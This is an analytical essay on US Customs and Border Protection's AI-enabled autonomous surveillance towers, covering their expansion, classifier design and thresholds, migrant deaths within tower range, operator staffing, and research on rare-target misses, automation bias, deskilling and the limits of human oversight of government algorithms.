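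CBP intends to move nearly all its towers into the second group. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the current numbers in June in its *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026). DHS merged four tower programmes into one in March 2022, and that programme has 803 towers in the field. CBP plans to add 1,497 long-range autonomous towers on coasts and at sea and to fit the existing ones with autonomous functions, for a total of about 2,300 by March 2034. One passage of the assessment gives 830 fielded towers, a figure that EFF repeated in July. This is probably a typo for 803, since 803 and 1,497 add up to exactly 2,300.

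The plan has grown quickly. In December 2022 CBP asked companies to bid for 296 new towers and 191 upgrades, according to *CBP Releases RFP For Consolidated Border Surveillance Tower Program* (2022). Until recently the programme's notional final size was 350 towers. Officials told GAO that they expected about $1 billion from the July 2025 budget law, and that an executive order on border security was part of the reason for the coastal towers.

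Anduril said in 2019 that it placed sensors in remote areas and typically excluded roads and cities from their scan patterns. In 2026, however, CBP sought permission for an Anduril tower in the coastal city of San Clemente, California, 75 miles from the border and a mile and a half inland. It would overlook most of the city, which has 62,000 people. CBP has also planned a test of a maritime version in the Great Lakes region, according to 404 Media's *CBP Is Testing Palmer Luckey's AI-Powered Surveillance Towers in the Great Lakes*. A New York Times investigation estimated that over a million people live where an AI tower could see them, counting both sides of the Mexican border, according to Raw Story's *Trump's surveillance towers can see into neighborhoods* (2026).

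### Fewer people at the screens

CBP has given staffing as its reason for automating surveillance, writing in 2022 that autonomous systems "are expected to reduce the number of personnel required to monitor surveillance systems". Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*, from March 2026, quotes this and notes that repeated GAO reports had found that DHS staffing did not keep up with the growing number of cameras and ground sensors. It also describes how, in 2006, the governor of Texas spent $5 million on border cameras that streamed to the web so that citizens could do the monitoring. Within three years most of the audience had stopped watching because the footage of empty border was dull.

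In January 2024, CBP officials told contractors that one of the twelve components of the agency's surveillance operation was autonomous and that they intended nine to be. The Markup (2024) reported that this would let agents leave the screens and work in the field. A later briefing, obtained by The Intercept (2025), described the same aim of replacing crews who watch camera feeds with systems that detect, identify, classify and track automatically.

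Using software to monitor the cameras is a sensible response to a staff shortage, and an agent who watches an empty hillside all night exercises little control. But it saves labour because people no longer see most of what the cameras record. If CBP cuts the number of operators while the number of towers nearly triples, each operator will also have less time for each alert, unless the software produces far fewer alerts. That depends on its false positive rate, which CBP has not published.

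GDIT, the information technology arm of General Dynamics, designed the newer Relocatable Autonomous Surveillance Tower to win work from DHS, which planned in 2026 to install AI upgrades in 148 camera towers and add 50 new ones. The tower has enough computing power to recognise images on site, so it does not have to transmit full-quality video to human monitors. It can operate over a satellite link and runs on solar power, whereas older towers needed line-of-sight microwave links and a diesel delivery every couple of days. CBP has since certified that GDIT's autonomous towers meet the 2025 law's conditions for funding, according to HSToday's *GDIT’s Autonomous Surveillance Towers Certified by U.S. Customs and Border Protection*.

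The satellite link makes oversight harder. When a control room receives the full video, a supervisor can check it after a death or a complaint for anything the software missed. If the tower sends only what it has already classified, that check depends on whether the tower keeps the rest of its footage and for how long. When a tower sends nothing all night, the operator cannot tell whether the valley was empty or the software failed to recognise people in it.

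### What an outsider can find out

The artist Dylan Anthony Gonzales tried to find out what the towers had recorded of him. He photographed them from the ground in West Texas and southern California and filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for federal records. In 2025 he showed the photographs at the University of California, Los Angeles, with the text of the requests on black plaques underneath. In one request he asks CBP for all media that an autonomous tower had obtained of him on 26 June 2024. He gives the tower's coordinates, near the Pacific end of the border, and says he was in its direct vicinity between noon and three.

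Gonzales had to give the place and hours in his request because there is no file under his name for an official to retrieve. Anduril says Lattice does not identify individuals, and CBP's form describes storage by event, each with its own identifier. Someone who walks a dog past a tower without noticing it cannot give those details. The requester may also have to act quickly, because the form indicates that CBP may keep imagery for only 30 days.

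Even a full answer would have had limits, because pictures would show that a camera had turned towards him but not necessarily whether the software had labelled him a person and with what confidence, whether an alert went out, or who dismissed it. Rosenthal presents the work as documenting the limits of transparency. Reporters in Arizona had a similar experience when a fixed tower turned its camera on them while they were on public land and CBP denied their request for the footage, according to The Border Chronicle's *Hidden in Plain Sight*.

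### Who chose the classes and the threshold

The public record only partly shows who set the categories. CBP decides in general terms what it wants detected, mostly people and vehicles. The companies turn this into classes that software can recognise, and their lists differ. Anduril's typical labels in 2019 were person, vehicle and drone. Mike Wagner, a GDIT vice-president, told Defense One that the models his company uses had learned to tell a cow from a person, a person with a long rifle, and a person with "a backpack that's full of potential contraband".

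A camera cannot see into a backpack. If that last class exists in the form Wagner described, someone outside government has turned a suspicion about migrants and smugglers into a label, and an agent who reads it may approach a family carrying water differently. Wagner was selling a product, so the real class may just be "person with backpack". GDIT did not train these models itself. Wagner said it had found another provider that did, using what border operations had seen over the past ten or twenty years, so a subcontractor he did not name chose the examples.

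CBP sets performance requirements for its towers, and GAO lists three key measures, in a document from November 2021: detection, availability (how much of the time a tower is working) and data transmission. None is named for classification, though "detection" may include some of it. The older towers met all three measures, but testing for future deployments had not begun when GAO reviewed the programme.

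CBP's announcement, Anduril's answers, GAO's assessment and the passages that EFF quotes from the privacy form all describe alerts, but none gives the threshold score for sending one or identifies who sets it. It could be a company engineer, a CBP programme office or the Border Patrol sector that uses the tower. They also don't explain whether a sector chief could have the threshold changed to reduce false positives, or to miss fewer people in a heatwave.

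Retraining is only slightly clearer. On its form, CBP indicates that it will maintain training data and adds that "these records should not be deleted", which seems to conflict with the 30-day period for imagery. EFF concludes that border residents' images will improve Anduril's product. In 2019 Anduril said it used the data only as needed for technical support to the government. Both could be true if support includes retraining, or the arrangement may have changed. In 2020 CBP said it would agree a deletion schedule for training data with the National Archives, but the Archives had no records of those discussions when EFF asked for them. For updates, Wagner said GDIT validates new technology "on our side" and then sends it to the field remotely. He did not mention CBP testing it in between, although it may do so.

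The tower setting that CBP most clearly controls is where the tower looks. San Clemente officials wanted the lease to ban surveillance of neighbourhoods. CBP offered to configure the tower to avoid scanning them but refused to be bound to this by contract, because a smuggling event that began at sea might move into residential streets and the system might keep tracking it there.

### Reversing an alert and answering for it

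An operator can dismiss an alert before a patrol reaches anyone. Time may not be the main obstacle to checking it, because a person walking at three miles an hour takes an hour to cover the range at which towers help classify people. The operator often has no second source, since the label, location and stills all come from one tower, and any live video comes from the same camera. The tower has already recorded the person by the time anyone sees the alert, and dismissing the alert does not by itself delete the images.

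In its inventory of AI uses, DHS judged that the system that tells people, animals and vehicles apart was not "rights-impacting", a label that brings extra safeguards. It reasoned that an agent reviews the output before making a decision. Just Security objected that the tool's purpose is to start a chain of events that leads officers to a person. The objection is persuasive because the software determines which people an officer will consider before any review takes place.

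No single body holds much of the responsibility for a bad result. Anduril says that CBP operates the towers after delivery, which is true but does not address responsibility for a flaw in the classifier. GAO found that the tower programme had run since 2022 without approved goals for cost, schedule and performance, so auditors had no agreed standard to judge it against. In October 2025 DHS decided to dissolve the office that oversaw its largest purchases, but officials told GAO that at least part of it was back by May 2026.

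According to EFF, an earlier GAO review found that CBP's policy for the towers addressed none of six key privacy protections. CBP accepted GAO's recommendation to fix this, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

Local councils have some leverage when a tower stands on their land. In Calexico, California, CBP planned to upgrade a decades-old camera tower beside a park. According to inewsource (2024), residents pressed the council in 2024 to ask, before it renewed the lease, who would be accountable for misuse or mistakes and whether CBP could program the cameras not to point at the park or at homes. The campaign against the renewal lost narrowly, after a recall election removed two officials critical of it.

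## Deaths within range of US border towers

In September 2026 MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego, a local news site, published a joint investigation into deaths near the towers. They counted more than 1,050 deaths within the advertised range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026, according to the news digest *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026). More than 110 of these were within range of the autonomous towers that Anduril has built since 2021. In each case the tower may have missed the person or sent an alert that led to nothing.

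### How the reporters counted

*MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) describes how reporters compared nearly 4,000 places where human remains had been found with the positions of nearly 600 towers. Texas was the largest gap in the existing records, because the state leaves death investigations to its counties and does not share the results online. The reporters asked sheriffs in 17 Texas counties for files and received usable ones from 14, totalling more than 4,000 pages and over 1,500 cases. Some counties charged $300 to $1,300, and some had lost records.

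More than 1,700 further cases came from Humane Borders, a group that keeps supply stations in the Arizona desert, and nearly 1,000 from the volunteer organisation No More Deaths. Its *US-Mexico Border Death Database* combines the files of medical examiners, coroners and sheriffs with two Border Patrol datasets that the group calls "very flawed". The reporters excluded any death whose record did not give a precise enough location for the remains.

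CBP does not publish a full map of its towers, so the reporters took tower positions from EFF's public map, which had reached 585 towers by EFF's count in January 2026. A death should count only if the tower was already standing when the person died, so the reporters spent months looking through satellite images from different dates to estimate when each tower went up. They used descriptions of the body and the scene to estimate when each person died, applying a framework they discussed with Greg Hess, who directs the medical examiner's office in Pima County, Arizona.

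*MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that the reporters consider 1,050 deaths an undercount because CBP publishes no map of its towers and their installation dates are inexact. The missing map is a good reason, since CBP has about 800 towers and the count leaves out deaths near some 200 of them. The inexact dates are a weaker reason because they can cause errors in both directions. For example, a person whose skeleton is found beside a six-month-old tower may have died before the tower was built. This matters most for deaths near Anduril's towers, which are the newest.

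A person within range of a tower is not always visible to it, because a hill can hide someone a few hundred yards away. The reporters analysed the terrain and concluded that most of the deaths did not happen in blind spots. *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that Times of San Diego counted at least 138 cases in four years in the Otay Mountain Wilderness, outside San Diego, and that MIT Technology Review estimated a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of the places where the remains lay. Terrain may have hidden many of the other places.

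Whether a tower could have detected a person earlier in their walk matters more than whether it had a clear view of the remains, because its radar responds to movement and someone who has collapsed has stopped moving. For most of the dead, nobody knows the route. A death five miles away, where the tower can track an object but not help agents classify it, is also weaker evidence against the software than a death close by.

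The total also does not show how often the towers fail. CBP puts towers where people cross, so some people would die near them even if the towers worked well. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how many people the towers detected and agents then reached. GAO found in 2017 that CBP's records of when surveillance technology led to an apprehension were inaccurate and unreliable, and agents told the reporters that keeping those records is still a low priority. The research organisation RAND wrote in a 2020 report that outcomes showing the towers' success "are not directly observable". The investigation does establish that roughly 90 people a year have died within range of the towers EFF has mapped, and that CBP has never audited those deaths.

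### José Morales Bernal and Graciela Gómez Hernández

José Morales Bernal, 31, crossed into southern New Mexico on the morning of 8 April 2024, within range of three Anduril towers that CBP had recently installed. O'Donnell and Guo (2026), in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, write that his crossing should have set off "a chain of technological alerts and human responses". Workers at a landfill spotted him before the Border Patrol did. He died of exposure, and his body lay 360 feet from the closest tower.

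At 360 feet (about 110 metres), a person is far inside the range at which the towers help agents classify what they see, so distance does not explain this death. A tower may have detected him. Anduril told the reporters that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed a detection, which is logically correct. If the tower did detect him, an alert went out and no agent reached him in time. The failure would then be CBP's, since its agents operate the towers.

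Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, replied by outlining how the towers work and said the agency evaluates them on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes. She did not list rescues separately, though they may fall under "mission outcomes". The reporters thought neither CBP nor Anduril had addressed the substance of their questions. General Dynamics referred them to CBP, and Elbit did not answer. Border Patrol staff in Big Bend, Texas, approved a visit in July 2026, but DHS headquarters refused it.

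*She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) describes a death near older and newer towers in California. Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman, crossed the border on 14 September 2025 and was lost within a couple of hours. She sent voice messages to her mother and sister as she walked, and in the last one, that afternoon, she said she could not go on. No one collected her remains for about two weeks. A General Dynamics tower stood a mile away, and an Anduril tower was 1.4 miles away on the far side of a hill.

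Her family knew that she was in trouble on the day it happened. When a tower misses someone and produces no alert, a message like hers is one of the few ways a person could discover the mistake in time. Cesar Ortigoza of the Armadillos, a volunteer search group, receives up to five calls a day from people looking for relatives missing at the border. If an agency used these calls to check its towers, it could search the recordings from the valley and afternoon in question.

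### Broken towers, cattle and unanswered alerts

Current and former agents and officials said people go unhelped near towers because some towers are broken, some software fails to recognise people, and some alerts get no response. Human control would have had a different effect in each case.

According to an internal memo that NBC News obtained in October 2024, 30 per cent of the older-style towers were broken. But GAO's 2026 assessment reported that the older towers met their availability target. The two documents may have covered different periods or counted outages differently. Border Patrol would not say whether the tower within sight of where Gómez Hernández died was working.

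Ordinary maintenance would have prevented these failures, but human review of alerts would not have, because a camera that is switched off produces no alerts to review. Human control matters here only secondarily, because control room staff who know which towers are down can send a drone or a patrol to cover the gap.

Agents described algorithms that classified groups of people as cattle, a more surprising failure because vendors advertise the ability to tell the two apart. A group is probably harder to classify than a lone walker, since several people close together at night can merge into one large warm shape. Wagner did not name the supplier of General Dynamics's software, but Government Technology identifies it as PureTech Systems, a company in Phoenix.

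An operator can correct the label when software mistakes people for cattle only if the tower also sends alerts for animals, which could be very numerous in ranching country. Otherwise, human control has to come earlier, when somebody tests the software on groups, at night and at long range, and sets the confidence threshold for discarding a sighting. Somebody could also review a random sample of the sightings labelled as cattle every week. This would cost little and reveal errors that operators otherwise could not notice. It would also improve the software, because the corrected labels could be used to retrain it.

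When alerts went unanswered, the tower had found somebody and the alert had reached a person with the authority to send help, which formally put a human in the loop. Agents told the reporters that they were stretched too thin to respond, so they lacked the time that meaningful human control requires. Requiring more human approval would not have saved anyone here, but more agents might have, as might a rule that passes an alert to a rescue team if nobody takes it up within, say, fifteen minutes.

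CBP's staffing argument for automation is strongest on this point, provided that 1,500 more towers do not send more alerts than the extra patrols can handle. Bryce Peterson of No More Deaths gives a less charitable explanation, that people in need of rescue "are not a priority". If he is right, extra staff would mostly lead to more arrests.

### No inquiry after a death

CBP has no requirement or procedure for checking whether a tower should have detected someone who died. Sources told the reporters that the agency has never audited deaths near its towers, though it has been able to do so since at least 2015. CBP has the tower locations and the alerts, which outsiders lack. The reporters could not establish in any given case whether the government saw a person and failed to reach them or never saw them.

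CBP also typically keeps footage for more than 30 days only if somebody opens an internal review. In Gómez Hernández's case, the agency had about two weeks left to save the footage after her remains were brought in. Other bodies near the towers lay unnoticed for weeks or months, and in many of those cases the footage was probably gone before anyone knew of the death.

Official records omit some deaths. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), CBP's guidelines do not treat a death as reportable if the person was not in custody, even when CBP staff find the remains. GAO found that many cases never reached the Border Patrol's tracking system for deaths and rescues. No More Deaths has found totals two to four times higher than CBP's in some periods.

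The damage to accountability goes beyond a lack of punishment. Morales Bernal's death could be the fault of Anduril's classifier, the official who accepted it, an overloaded agent, or nobody, if he was out of the camera's view until too late. An inquiry might well clear Anduril in many of the 110 cases. Without an inquiry, the company cannot learn which groups its software misses, and CBP cannot learn whether to buy better software or hire more agents before it spends another $1 billion on towers.

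Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that DHS relies on a fallacy when it defends such tools by saying that a human reviews the output. The defence also fails for people whom a tower misses, because there is no output to review. Only examining the deaths afterwards can reveal those errors. The reporters recommended that CBP audit past deaths, record deaths and apprehensions properly, and investigate each new death as a possible surveillance failure. These investigations would probably improve accountability most, and starting them as soon as someone finds a body would also stop the deletion of any remaining footage.

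### Whether towers push people onto deadlier routes

Critics also point to people who die far from any tower because they took a detour to avoid one. In 1994, before the autonomous towers existed, the US government adopted a policy called Prevention Through Deterrence, which pushed migrants away from crossing points in cities such as San Diego and El Paso and into the desert, according to Coda Story. Humanitarian groups argue that surveillance technology now pushes migrants away from monitored areas within the desert.

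Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* reports that border authorities blame smugglers for the deaths and say they need surveillance to find and save people. Smugglers do choose many of the routes, but when one takes a group on a longer route to avoid a camera, the camera has influenced that choice, so smugglers and surveillance can both contribute to the deaths.

Much of the evidence comes from Sam Chambers, a University of Arizona researcher who maps deaths in the Sonoran Desert. He and his colleague Boyce used death records from the Pima County medical examiner and information on migrants' movements from No More Deaths, which maintains water stations in the desert (Undark, 2021). Chambers told the public broadcaster AZPM that searchers found remains in different places before and after surveillance technology went up. He takes this to mean that towers force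 people onto routes with more dangerous heat and terrain. Coda Story notes that little research exists and cites a peer-reviewed 2019 study by researchers from the University of Arizona and Earlham College.

The Conversation goes further, stating that research on the location of remains "does demonstrate" that towers have pushed migrants onto more lethal routes, but this claim is too strong. A shift in where people die after a tower goes up could have other causes, since the number of agents, the length of the border wall and the rules on asylum changed in the same years. Where remains are found also depends on where volunteers search. A convincing test would compare similar valleys with and without new towers over the same period, and count crossings as well as deaths.

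CBP recorded at least 895 deaths in the 2022 fiscal year, 57 per cent more than the year before, according to Del Valle, a reporter at The Verge. This rise does not show whether crossing became more dangerous, because many more people may have been crossing and nobody knows what share of journeys end in death.

Still, towers could plausibly push people onto more dangerous routes. RAND judged that the towers' likely deterrent effect on crossings outweighs any improvement in what agents can see. If towers deter people from crossing in one valley, some will give up and others will try to cross elsewhere. Reporting from San Diego also describes migrants taking longer and more dangerous routes as surveillance expanded. It seems likely that towers displace some people and that some of them die as a result, but no one has a reliable estimate of how many.

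About three-quarters of the deaths that the 2026 investigation located were outside the range of any mapped tower. This fits the displacement argument, but it would also be true if the towers covered only a small part of the desert.

Better detection would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because a tower that never missed anyone would give people more reason to go around it. Having an operator check every alert would not help either, because people who take the longer route never trigger one. What affects them is where the towers are placed, and CBP officials already decide that themselves, with as much time as they need. But nobody requires those officials to count deaths on the surrounding routes when they choose the sites.

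## What operators can and cannot do

On the Canadian border, the Border Patrol's civilian Law Enforcement Information Systems Specialists do most of the monitoring of tower feeds. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) lists their duties as answering radio calls from agents in the field, monitoring camera towers and ground sensors, and writing and reviewing intelligence reports. If an agent calls for help while a sensor goes off, the same person may have to deal with both.

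### More cameras, the same number of watchers

Between the end of fiscal year 2019 and the end of fiscal year 2024, the Border Patrol added 28 camera towers and 1,450 ground sensors along this border, bringing the totals to roughly 120 towers and 5,000 sensors. By the end of that period it had filled 88 of its 115 specialist posts, or 77 per cent. It had also filled 88 posts in 2018, out of 105, when an older and lower-paid version of the job still existed.

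Filling one seat day and night takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time employees. Eighty-eight employees can therefore keep about 21 seats filled, if nobody is ill, on leave or busy supervising. Across eight sectors, that is fewer than three people at a time for each sector, with about six towers and 240 sensors apiece. This somewhat overstates the load, because many sensors also send their pictures straight to agents.

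The vacancy rate was highest where the most people crossed. In 2024 agents in the Swanton sector, which covers Vermont and parts of New York and New Hampshire, apprehended 19,773 people, nearly four-fifths of the total for the whole northern border. Swanton had filled 57 per cent of its specialist posts, while the Spokane sector, with 167 apprehensions, had filled 92 per cent. Officials in three sectors told GAO that staff shortages in their communications centres reduced their ability to monitor the technology.

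Officials blamed low pay, slow background checks and the lack of a career path. The senior official in charge of workforce planning said the Border Patrol had no plans to improve recruitment or retention and expected specialists to leave for better jobs. GAO recommended a plan, and DHS agreed. In July 2026 DHS reported that it was working on recruitment and retention incentives and expected to complete them by 29 January 2027. But when GAO asked for documents, CBP had nothing to add.

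Autonomous towers seem likely to ease this shortage, though only three of the northern towers were autonomous in 2024. GAO director Heather MacLeod (2026) noted in *Northern Border Security*, her testimony to Congress, that such towers do not need continuous monitoring because they send alerts. They also change the operator's task from searching for people on camera to judging what the software has picked out. People make different mistakes at these two tasks, and some researchers worry that judging the software's detections for long enough makes people worse at searching.

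### Missing what rarely appears

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see. In a later version with simulated X-rays of luggage, volunteers missed about 20 per cent of the weapons when half the bags held one, and more than 40 per cent when 2 per cent did.

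Professional training does not remove the tendency to miss rare targets. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners examined five sets of X-rays. Only the fourth set contained many guns, knives and bombs. The screeners were better at spotting weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth, where weapons were scarce again.

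People miss very rare targets even more often. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-scanning game in which players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. In the experiment closest to a border control room, which simulated surveillance with several video cameras, participants missed about 45 per cent of the threats when only two occurred in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013).

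People's tendency to miss rare targets may be partly an artefact of the laboratory. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that volunteers who could correct their last answer caught many of their own misses. They had seen the target but had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "absent". An operator watching a hillside has no such button to press. But when Wolfe's group gave volunteers the same chance in a baggage task, they still missed many of the rare weapons, so hasty key presses cannot be the whole explanation.

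Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They distinguished two possible causes of a miss. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. Sensitivity did not change reliably, but the criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that nothing was there.

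Sharper cameras would do little to change an operator's criterion. In experiments, the criterion shifted much more when people were told after every picture whether they had been right, because repeatedly hearing "correct, nothing there" teaches people to expect nothing. Tower operators rarely hear that they missed somebody, so their criterion may shift less than it does in the laboratory. In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the shift disappeared without feedback. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which can be a sign that journals passed over the weaker results.

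If the effect does carry over to border work, it is an argument for automation. Suppose again that 10,000 things move past a tower in a week and 100 of them are people. For an operator watching everything, people make up 1 per cent of what appears. If software flags 95 of the people and 198 other things, nearly a third of the alerts show a person, and the operator should be much readier to believe that any given alert does. However, nobody is now looking for the five people the software missed.

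### Accepting the software's answer

Automation bias can lead to an error of action, such as sending a patrol after a calf because the system labelled it a person. It can also lead to an error of omission, when the operator ignores a shape on the live video because no alert came with it. Errors of omission are probably more dangerous at the border, and they are harder to study because they leave no record.

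In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people accept advice, using a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft with help from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied the helper's supposed competence and the difficulty of the task, and asked participants what they knew about AI.

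Survey participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If this holds for operators, a half-day course on a new tower could do harm by teaching them enough to trust the software but not enough to know when it fails. But the participants were members of the public who had nothing to lose by being wrong, and a survey can't show what happens after six months with the same machine.

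Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied public administration more directly in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants considered an imagined personnel decision about schoolteachers. The first compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert, and its 605 participants did not defer more to the algorithm. The second, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from a machine or a person, which the researchers called selective adherence.

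The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither pattern. This may be because the Dutch tax authority had recently been caught wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory risk algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The study therefore does not prove that officials follow advice selectively, but it gives a good reason to check whether they do. A screening officer who dismisses alerts about travellers who look respectable and acts on the rest would be exercising judgment, but the result could be worse than if the officer had always followed the software's advice.

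Neither study covers the effect of a long run of correct answers. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with volunteers who flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This suggests that the better a tower becomes at telling people from cattle, the less likely its operator is to catch the remaining mistakes, though the total number of errors may still fall.

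### Whether people lose the skill

The most discussed recent evidence of deskilling, in which people lose a skill after letting a machine do the task, comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. For a trial, they used it on some days and not on others.

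In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for nearly 28 years on average.

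The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software on. The doctors were busier, and the patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

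In the same study, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months before. If the software worked and the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the aided rate should have been higher than the earlier one. Either the patients and workload had changed, or the doctors had become less attentive whether the software was on or off.

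A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one growth of five millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. For the seven less experienced doctors, they were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

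The two results are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the tool has gone. In that case the Polish doctors had started to look less hard, rather than forgotten how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues mention two experiments. In one, doctors' eyes moved less over the picture when software was helping them, and in the other, readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

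No published study appears to have measured deskilling in border agents, tower operators or watchlist staff, so the claim that autonomous towers will deskill their operators is an inference from other fields. Evidence is limited even in medicine, where *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

The inference is reasonable for one situation, when a tower's software fails and an operator who normally waits for alerts has to search the video by eye. That operator is in the position of the Polish doctors. The comparison is weaker for the workforce as a whole, since the specialists on the northern border don't have 28 years of experience to lose. Many leave after a short time, so the more likely problem is that new operators who start with autonomous towers never learn to search by eye.

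CBP is about to convert hundreds of older towers and could use the change to test this. Before each conversion, it could show operators recorded footage with a known number of people, then repeat the test a year later. Comparing their results with those of operators at towers still awaiting conversion would avoid most of the problems in the Polish study.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

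In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green used evidence of this kind to argue that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask. He argued that they fail to spot bad advice and often make the decision worse when they override an algorithm. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful".

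He also claims that such rules do harm. A government that wants to use a flawed or controversial tool can make it seem acceptable, without improving it, by pointing to the official who reviews its output. The official also takes the blame when the tool goes wrong. DHS's treatment of its towers fits this claim well, since the department decided that the classification software was not "rights-impacting" partly because an agent looks at the result.

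Green proposed moving the burden of proof to the agency, and did not conclude that governments should remove the human. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all, and show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price in effect replied to Green in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agreed that lawmakers often add a human without thinking about what the human is for, but pointed out that correcting errors is only one possible purpose. A human may also be there to keep things going when the system breaks, explain a decision to the person it affects, slow a process down, or be answerable for it. An official who is poor at catching a classifier's mistakes may still be good at listening to a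 traveller who says the computer has confused her with somebody else. On this view, Green's evidence shows that oversight often fails at correcting errors, and the law should specify what the human is there to do.

Another answer is that operators' performance is not fixed. Most of the experiments measure what people do with a given screen, workload and rate of targets, all of which an agency can change. Green could accept this, since he proposes that agencies prove their arrangement works. But his proposal would be easy to weaken in practice. An agency could test operators on easy cases and get the favourable result through a public hearing. The resulting approval would be more convincing than "an agent reviews the output", but just as misleading.

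I'd put the weight on Green's burden of proof all the same.

### What could help operators

Airports already test X-ray screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low have to take remedial training. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also improve detection of real ones. In one of their experiments, volunteers searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent, without increasing false alarms.

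About three-quarters of the gain was for the letter that the experimenters planted more often, because volunteers looked more at shapes resembling it, as eye-tracking showed. A border agency that tests its operators with clips of men walking upright would therefore train them mainly to see such men. The clips would also have to show people lying down, in groups and carrying children, which are cases where software is likely to fail too.

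Other evidence is less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also raised false alarms. In breast screening, planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Control rooms that cannot staff even one operator position cannot add a second reader, so planted clips may still be the better choice there.

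Regular practice without the tool may not be enough to prevent deskilling. Aviation has adopted this remedy, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In the Polish study, however, doctors did nearly half of their examinations without the software after it arrived, and detection fell in those examinations. Practice may need to be combined with testing. An operator could spend an hour searching a tower's video with alerts hidden, and a supervisor could then compare the operator's detections with the software's. This would also reveal people whom the software had missed.

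Rotation helps with fatigue. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar watch for the Royal Air Force, found that people watching a dial for two hours missed more signals after the first half hour. European aviation security rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review. A sector with two or three specialists on duty, one of them on the radio, cannot rotate staff like this until it fills its vacancies. Rotation also does not reduce the rare-target effect, because a rested operator still expects to see nothing.

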